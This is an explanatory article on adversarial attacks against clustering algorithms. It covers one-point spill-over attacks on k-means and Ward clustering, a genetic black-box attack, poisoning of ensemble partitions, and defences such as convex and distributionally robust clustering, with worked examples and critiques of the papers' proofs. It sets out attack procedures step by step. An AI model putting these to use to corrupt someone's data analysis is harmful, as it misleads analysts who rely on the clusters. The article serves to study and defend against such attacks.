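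Suppose six points lie on a line at 0, 5.6, 5.7, 9, 10 and 11. The best split into two clusters, meaning the one with the lowest total squared distance to the centroids, is {0, 5.6, 5.7} and {9, 10, 11}, with a total of 23.29. The next-best split leaves 0 on its own and has a total of 24.71. If an attacker moves the point at 5.7 to 10, the best split puts the unaltered point at 5.6 with the high points. The total is then 17.49, compared with 17.68 if 5.6 stays with 0.

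K-means may not find this split. If it restarts from the old centroids, at 3.77 and 10, the point at 5.6 is still closer to the lower centroid, and the algorithm stops with 5.6 in its old cluster. If it starts from 0 and 10, it finds the better split.

A shorter move of less than 0.2 is enough, because the best split puts 5.6 with the high points whenever the altered point lies between 5.86 and 10.1. Beyond 10.1, the altered point pulls the high cluster's centroid too far from 5.6, and the attack fails.

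### One altered point

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, wrote that targeted attacks "do not translate well" to clustering, because clustering has no true labels or cost function to guide them. They looked for a middle ground in which the attacker picks two clusters and moves a few points from one into the other.

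In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, the same three researchers altered only one point and counted how many points changed cluster. Their attack works as follows:

1. Compute the centroid of the target cluster.
2. In the other cluster, find the point nearest to that centroid. This is the point to alter.
3. Set a limit on the change to each feature, so that the altered point won't look like an outlier.
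4. Try a perturbation within these limits, run the clustering algorithm on the whole dataset, and measure the co-membership distance between the old and new clusterings.
5. Repeat, and keep the perturbation that gives the largest distance.

The search has no gradient to follow, so it fits a smooth surface to the scores of the perturbations tried so far and uses that surface to choose what to try next. The researchers report that this method worked much better than genetic algorithms or simulated annealing and was less sensitive to its settings.

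### Avoiding suspicion

An analyst who notices a strange point may delete it, which would undo the attack. The limits in step 3 therefore depend on Mahalanobis depth. For a single feature, this depth equals $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. The depth is 1 at the mean, 0.5 at one standard deviation and 0.1 at three.

With two well-separated clusters, the overall mean lies in the empty gap between them, so a depth computed over the whole dataset would be misleading. The researchers instead compute a depth for each cluster and add the depths. For images, they do this for each pixel separately and take the lowest result. They choose the limits so that at least a tenth of the dataset has a lower depth than the altered point.

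For images, this is a lenient test. One altered MNIST digit had a depth of 0.067, so at least one of its pixels was 3.7 or more standard deviations from the mean of both clusters. Yet about half of the images in the dataset had a lower depth, because an ordinary image with 784 pixels is likely to have an unusual value somewhere. The measure also treats each pixel separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

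Cinà and colleagues later found that the altered images contained pixel values above the maximum, which is 255 for MNIST and 16 for the UCI digits, a set of 8×8 images. Anyone who checked the range of the data would have caught these images. When they cut the values back to the maximum, the number of points that changed cluster fell from 24 to 21 in one test and from 11 to 9 in another.

### What the theorem proves

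*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* also contains a proof that spill-over can occur in k-means. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the centroids and $n_1$ the number of points in the first cluster. The attacker takes a point $x$ from the side of the first cluster that faces the second, and moves it exactly onto $c_2$. This leaves $c_2$ where it was, but the first centroid moves away from the border, to

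$$c_1'=c_1-\frac{x-c_1}{n_1-1}$$

Take another point $y$ in the first cluster, on the same side of $c_1$ as $x$. Let $\alpha=\|y-c_2\|^2-\|y-c_1\|^2$ be its margin, which is positive as long as $y$ is closer to its own centroid. After the move, $y$ is closer to $c_2$ if

$$\alpha<\frac{\|x-c_1\|^2}{(n_1-1)^2}+\frac{2\,(x-c_1)\cdot(y-c_1)}{n_1-1}$$

The old grouping of the unaltered points is then no longer stable, so k-means would reassign $y$. But a dataset isn't guaranteed to contain such a point, which only "may exist" according to the theorem.

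In the example above, the margin of the point at 5.6 is 16.0 and the right-hand side is 4.5, so the condition fails. This is why k-means doesn't move the point when it restarts from the old centroids. The best split still changes, so spill-over can occur even when the condition fails.

For a case where it holds, replace 5.6 and 5.7 with 6.8 and 6.9, and start k-means from 6.8 and 11. It stops with {0, 6.8, 6.9} and {9, 10, 11}. Moving 6.9 to 10 lowers the first centroid from 4.57 to 3.4. The point at 6.8 is now 3.4 from the low centroid and 3.2 from the high one, so it changes cluster. (This grouping was fragile from the start, since k-means started from 0 and 11 would have put both points with the high ones before any attack.)

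The right-hand side shrinks as the cluster grows. In a cluster of 79 points, removing $x$ shifts the centroid by only 1/78 of its distance from $x$, and the border by half as much. Only points in a very thin strip along the border can switch clusters in this way.

A point at the other cluster's centroid has the greatest possible depth in that cluster, so the outlier test would never flag it. A person might still notice it, because the average of many handwritten 1s is a blurred image that nobody would write.

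### How many points moved

The researchers tested the attack on six pairs of clusters. The counts in the table appear to include the altered point, and this is explicit for k-means. The attack on the wheat seeds therefore moved only one unaltered point into another cluster.

| Data | Algorithm | Size of the cluster | Points that left it | Points with a lower depth than the altered one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
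| UCI digits, 4 to 1 | Ward | 181 | 24 | 10% |
| UCI digits, 9 to 8 | Ward | 164 | 21 | 28.5% |
| MNIST, 4 to 1 | Ward | 192 | 11 | 49% |
| MNIST, 3 to 2 | Ward | 176 | 2 | 83% |
| Wheat seeds, Rosa to Kama | k-means | 79 | 2 | 28% |
| Hand postures, grab to point | k-means | 209 | 5 | 27% |

The attack may have corrected an error when it moved the unaltered seed to another cluster. The wheat data contain 70 seeds of each variety, so at least nine of the 79 seeds in the Rosa cluster must have been Kama, and the unaltered seed may have been one of them.

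The small numbers for k-means are consistent with the theorem's thin strip. Ward clustering can misplace far more points at once because it merges groups, so a slight change can send a whole group into a different cluster. Suppose six points lie at 0, 1, 5, 5.2, 9 and 10. Ward first forms three pairs. The middle pair then joins 9 and 10 because that adds 19.4 to the total squared distance, while joining 0 and 1 would add 21.2. If an attacker moves the point at 1 to 2, joining the low pair adds only 16.8, so 5 and 5.2 join that pair instead, and the altered point stays in its original cluster.

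Results from Cinà and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens with real data. They repeated the two tests on UCI digits with their own attack, 20 times at each of three limits on the change per pixel. Exactly 24 points changed cluster in every run of one test, and 21 in every run of the other. The number probably depends on the size of a branch in the tree, so a stronger attack on the same branch would not move more points. Zheng and Li describe a similar pattern in convex clustering, where the number of changed points rises in steps as the perturbation grows.

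A targeted attacker can move a chosen sample they have no access to by altering a single other point, but the rest of the branch moves with the sample.

### A genetic search

The attack by Cinà and colleagues can alter many points at once. The attacker chooses a set of points in a victim cluster, namely those nearest to the target cluster's centroid, and solves

$$\min_\delta\ \text{AMI}\big(f(X),\,f(X+\delta)\big)+\lambda\,\|\delta\|_0\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

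Here $X$ is the dataset, $f$ is the clustering algorithm, and AMI is the adjusted mutual information, which decreases as the clustering changes more. The perturbation can alter only the chosen points and cannot change any single value by more than a fixed limit.

The penalty multiplies the number of altered values by the largest change. For δ = (3, 0, −4), it is 2 × 4 = 8, which is more than the L1 norm (7) and the L2 norm (5). The penalty is never smaller than either norm, so keeping it low keeps both norms low.

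In the main experiments, λ was 1/255 divided by the total number of values in the dataset. If those values run from 0 to 1, the penalty cannot exceed 0.004, while the adjusted mutual information ranges from about 0 to 1. The penalty therefore matters mainly when two attacks do almost equal damage.

The search is a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with one random perturbation.
2. Pick an earlier perturbation at random, favouring those with a low objective.
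3. Combine it with the latest one by swapping some of their entries.
4. Add random noise to about 5% of the entries that the attacker may change, and occasionally reset one to zero. Clip anything over the limit.
5. Run the clustering algorithm on the altered data and record the objective.
6. Go back to the second step. After 110 queries, return the best perturbation found.

This genetic algorithm evaluates only one new perturbation per generation, which takes fewer queries than evaluating a large population, as most genetic algorithms do. It never discards old perturbations, and it favors good ones only mildly. It selects a perturbation with probability proportional to $e^{-l}$, where $l$ is the objective, so one that destroys the clustering is only about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that has no effect.

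Cinà and colleagues let each feature move only towards the target cluster's centroid. If the victim cluster's centroid is (2, 8) and the target cluster's is (5, 1), the first feature can only increase and the second can only decrease.

They prove that the search finds the best permitted perturbation with probability 1 if it runs forever. This holds because a mutation can turn any permitted perturbation into any other and the algorithm keeps everything it finds. Pure random guessing has the same guarantee. The proof gives no guarantee for a search of 110 queries, and the probabilities involved can be tiny. For an MNIST image, the chance that one mutation adds noise to all 784 pixels is about 1 in $10^{1020}$. When the direction is restricted, the guarantee covers only perturbations that satisfy the restriction, and the best of those may be worse than the best overall.

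### Images and newspaper articles

Cinà and colleagues tested k-means++ (k-means with well-spread starting centroids), Ward clustering and spectral clustering. On Fashion-MNIST, they perturbed images of ankle boots towards the shirts, altering between 1% and 60% of the boot images. On CIFAR-10, they perturbed images of aeroplanes and then frogs towards the cars. All three algorithms got steadily worse as the perturbation grew, and spectral clustering was less robust than k-means.

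For CIFAR-10, the attack altered features computed by a neural network, not pixels. The researchers then had to search for images with the altered features, using the feature-collision method from *Poison Frogs!*.

They also attacked articles about baseball and gun politics from the 20 Newsgroups collection. One defender ran k-means 20 times from random starts and kept the clustering with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. A second defender used the same score to choose among three versions of spectral clustering. Both still lost much of their accuracy, although choosing among versions seemed to help spectral clustering when the perturbations were small.

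### Comparing the two attacks

To compare directly with the spill-over attack, Cinà and colleagues altered a single point, under that attack's limit on the change to each feature. They used 150 queries for the digits, 50 for the hand postures and 20 for the wheat seeds. The table gives averages over 20 runs for the genetic attack.

| Data | Values altered, spill-over attack | Values altered, genetic attack | Points moved, spill-over attack | Points moved, genetic attack |
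|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI digits, 4 to 1 | 14 | 7 | 24 | 24 |
| UCI digits, 9 to 8 | 54 | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| MNIST, 4 to 1 | 152 | 75 | 11 | 12 |
| MNIST, 3 to 2 | 413 | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hand postures | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The genetic attack altered fewer values in every test, partly because it penalises altered values and the spill-over attack doesn't. But its perturbations were sometimes larger. For the MNIST 4s, their average L2 length was 783, compared with 585 for the spill-over attack.

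On the MNIST 3s, the genetic attack moved 12 points even with a limit half as large. The earlier result of 2 therefore came from a weak search, not a robust clustering. As with classifiers, a failed attack is poor evidence that no better one exists.

A change to 30 pixels can be visible. The largest change to a single pixel averaged 145 out of 255 brightness levels, which would show up as bright or dark specks.

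### The target cluster is missing from the objective

Both attacks have a target cluster, but their objectives reward any change in the clustering. With two clusters, the co-membership distance is the same whether 24 points move from the cluster of 4s to the cluster of 1s or 24 points move the other way. With three or more clusters, points could end up in one the attacker never considered. The target affects only which points the attacker alters and, in the genetic attack, the direction the attacker moves them.

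*On the Robustness of Clustering Algorithms to Adversarial Attacks* (Cinà, 2019), a master's thesis that contains an early version of the genetic attack, gives an example in which users are grouped as authorised, guest or rejected. An attack that deliberately moves users from "rejected" to "authorised" is targeted, while an attack is indiscriminate if any move is worth the same to the attacker. By this standard, the thesis's "Adversarial Target Clustering" algorithm has an indiscriminate objective and a targeted direction.

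The direction does have a visible effect. When Cinà attacked an image of a 6 with 0 as the target, faint pixels in the shape of a 0 appeared around the 6.

To move a chosen point $y$ without altering it, an attacker would need a different objective. For k-means, it could be $\|y-c_2\|^2-\|y-c_1\|^2$, computed with the new centroids after each run. This changes more smoothly than the clustering and drops below zero when $y$ joins the target cluster. The theorem's condition also suggests a different choice of $x$. For a given $y$, the best point to move onto $c_2$ is the one that maximizes the condition's right-hand side. That point lies far from $c_1$, in roughly the direction of $y$, and isn't always the one nearest to $c_2$. Neither attack chooses $x$ this way.

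### What a "black-box" attacker already has

Both attacks are black-box in the sense that the attacker can't see inside the clustering algorithm. But the attacker has the complete dataset, can alter part of it and can have the defender cluster it again after every change. Each query is the whole dataset, rather than a single input as in an attack on a classifier. A company probably wouldn't re-cluster its malware collection 110 times for an outsider.

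An attacker with the complete dataset hardly needs those queries. They could run the common clustering algorithms locally, see which one best reproduces the defender's clusters, and attack that one. Cinà and colleagues' test with a surrogate dataset is closer to a realistic black-box attack.

An attack may also work on a clustering algorithm it wasn't designed for. Chhabra and colleagues made 25 altered digits against each of four algorithms: k-means, a Gaussian mixture model, complete linkage and Ward. All 100 images also worked against the other three algorithms. However, they allowed changes of up to 40 to pixel values that range from 0 to 16, and they describe the result as a worst case. They couldn't get good results against spectral clustering.

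The spill-over attack also assumes that the attacker knows the defender's distance measure only to within an error ζ. A second theorem is meant to show that a point that spills over under the approximate measure also does so under the true one, but the proof doesn't establish this. A point $y$ has spilled over if its distance to the second centroid minus its distance to the first is negative. The proof shows only that this difference is greater than some negative number, so it could still be positive. The conclusion does hold if the centroids are the same under both measures and $y$ is closer to the second by more than 2ζ under the approximate measure.

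### From clusterings to classifiers

Cinà and colleagues also checked whether images made to attack k-means++ fool classifiers. They altered test images of ankle boots and shirts and gave them to five classifiers trained on the full Fashion-MNIST training set: two support vector machines, two random forests and a neural network. Accuracy fell for all five as the perturbation grew, but the neural network remained the most accurate.

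Omari and colleagues found transfer in the opposite direction, from a neural network to k-means. Transfer in both directions may have a simple explanation. The genetic attack adds some of the average shirt to a boot, and a classifier trained to recognise shirts should respond to that. But the only reported result is accuracy, so we don't know how many altered boots the classifiers labelled as shirts. The experiment also has no comparison with random noise of the same size.

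### Attacking the votes instead of the data

Ensemble clustering combines many clusterings of the same data, called basic partitions. They may come from repeated runs or from different organisations that don't want to share their raw data. For each pair of points, the method counts how many partitions put them in the same cluster, then clusters the points using these counts.

Suppose two partitions group four points as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a third groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Points 3 and 4 share a cluster in two of the three partitions, so they stay together. An attacker who controls one of the first two partitions can replace it with a copy of the third. Point 3 now shares a cluster with 1 and 2 in two partitions and with 4 in only one, so it changes cluster, although nobody has altered any data.

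In 2022, Kumar, Kumar and Shao tested an attack on ensembles of 1,500 partitions in *Generative Adversarial Attack on Ensemble Clustering*. They treated the labels from a k-means run as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to alter the partitions. They kept the 500 partitions that changed most and restored the others. They then trained a variational autoencoder to produce partitions that have a similar effect but look more like the originals.

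The table shows clustering accuracy for six of the eleven datasets. The middle column is a control, in which an ordinary autoencoder rebuilds the partitions without any attack.

| Dataset | Original partitions | Rebuilt, no attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56% | 54% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| USPS digits | 46% | 45% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 17% | 16% |
| Amazon products | 53% | 50% | 8% |
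| Webcam objects | 60% | 56% | 17% |

The attack did serious damage on most datasets, but on CIFAR-10 about three-quarters of the loss came from the rebuilding alone. The direct gradient attack usually did slightly more damage, but the autoencoder had the advantage of changing the partitions less on nine of the eleven datasets.

Kumar and colleagues report that their attack usually moves more points than the two attacks on the data, for example 20 on the MNIST 2s and 3s compared with 2 and 12. The comparison isn't fair, because the other two attacks changed one data point, whereas this one can rewrite the cluster memberships of many. The paper also compares perturbation sizes, but it measures those of its own attack in the partitions, while the figures for the other attacks are distances between images.

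This attack, too, aims only to do damage, but control over partitions would also be very useful to a targeted attacker. Suppose the final clustering puts two points together if more than half of the 1,500 partitions do, and the attacker controls 500. If between 25% and 75% of the other 1,000 partitions put a pair together, the attacker can decide the outcome for that pair. Outside that range, the attacker can't change the outcome.

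### Guarantees and defences since 2025

The clearest guarantee against spill-over is for convex clustering. Zheng and Li apply a known condition for recovering a given set of clusters to altered data. With two clusters and equal weights for all pairs of points, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{largest distance within a cluster}}{\text{number of points in that cluster}}<\frac{\text{distance between the two means}}{\text{number of points in total}}$$

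and it must hold for both clusters. If the altered data still satisfy it, some penalty weight gives the original clusters, and no point spills over at that setting.

This protects only data that are already well separated. If the two clusters have equal numbers of points, no two points in the same cluster can be further apart than half the distance between the cluster means. The first six-point example fails the test even before the attack, since 5.7/3 = 1.9 is more than 6.23/6 = 1.04.

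In *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026) choose centroids that minimise the worst average squared distance from points to their nearest centroids, over all distributions within some radius of the observed one. The radius is a Wasserstein-2 distance, the root mean square distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving one of $N$ points by a distance $D$ changes the distribution by at most $D/\sqrt N$. In the six-point example, the attacker moved a point by 4.3, so a radius of 4.3/√6 = 1.76 is enough to include the original data.

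The guarantee covers the average distance to the centroids, not which cluster a particular point belongs to. A spill-over attack can succeed while barely changing that average. In experiments, Malik and colleagues report better results than other methods on data with outliers and noise, but not against an attacker who alters a point to make others move. They note that some earlier robust methods give less weight to the points furthest from the centroids. Those methods would still give full weight to a point moved exactly onto the other cluster's centroid, as in the spill-over theorem.

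Poisoning one class can also affect how other classes are clustered, even when the clustering network stays fixed after training. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, poisoning training images from a single class was enough for a trigger added to test images to disrupt the clustering of other classes, while clean images still clustered fairly well. Because the affected test images carry the trigger, this attack doesn't move unaltered points.
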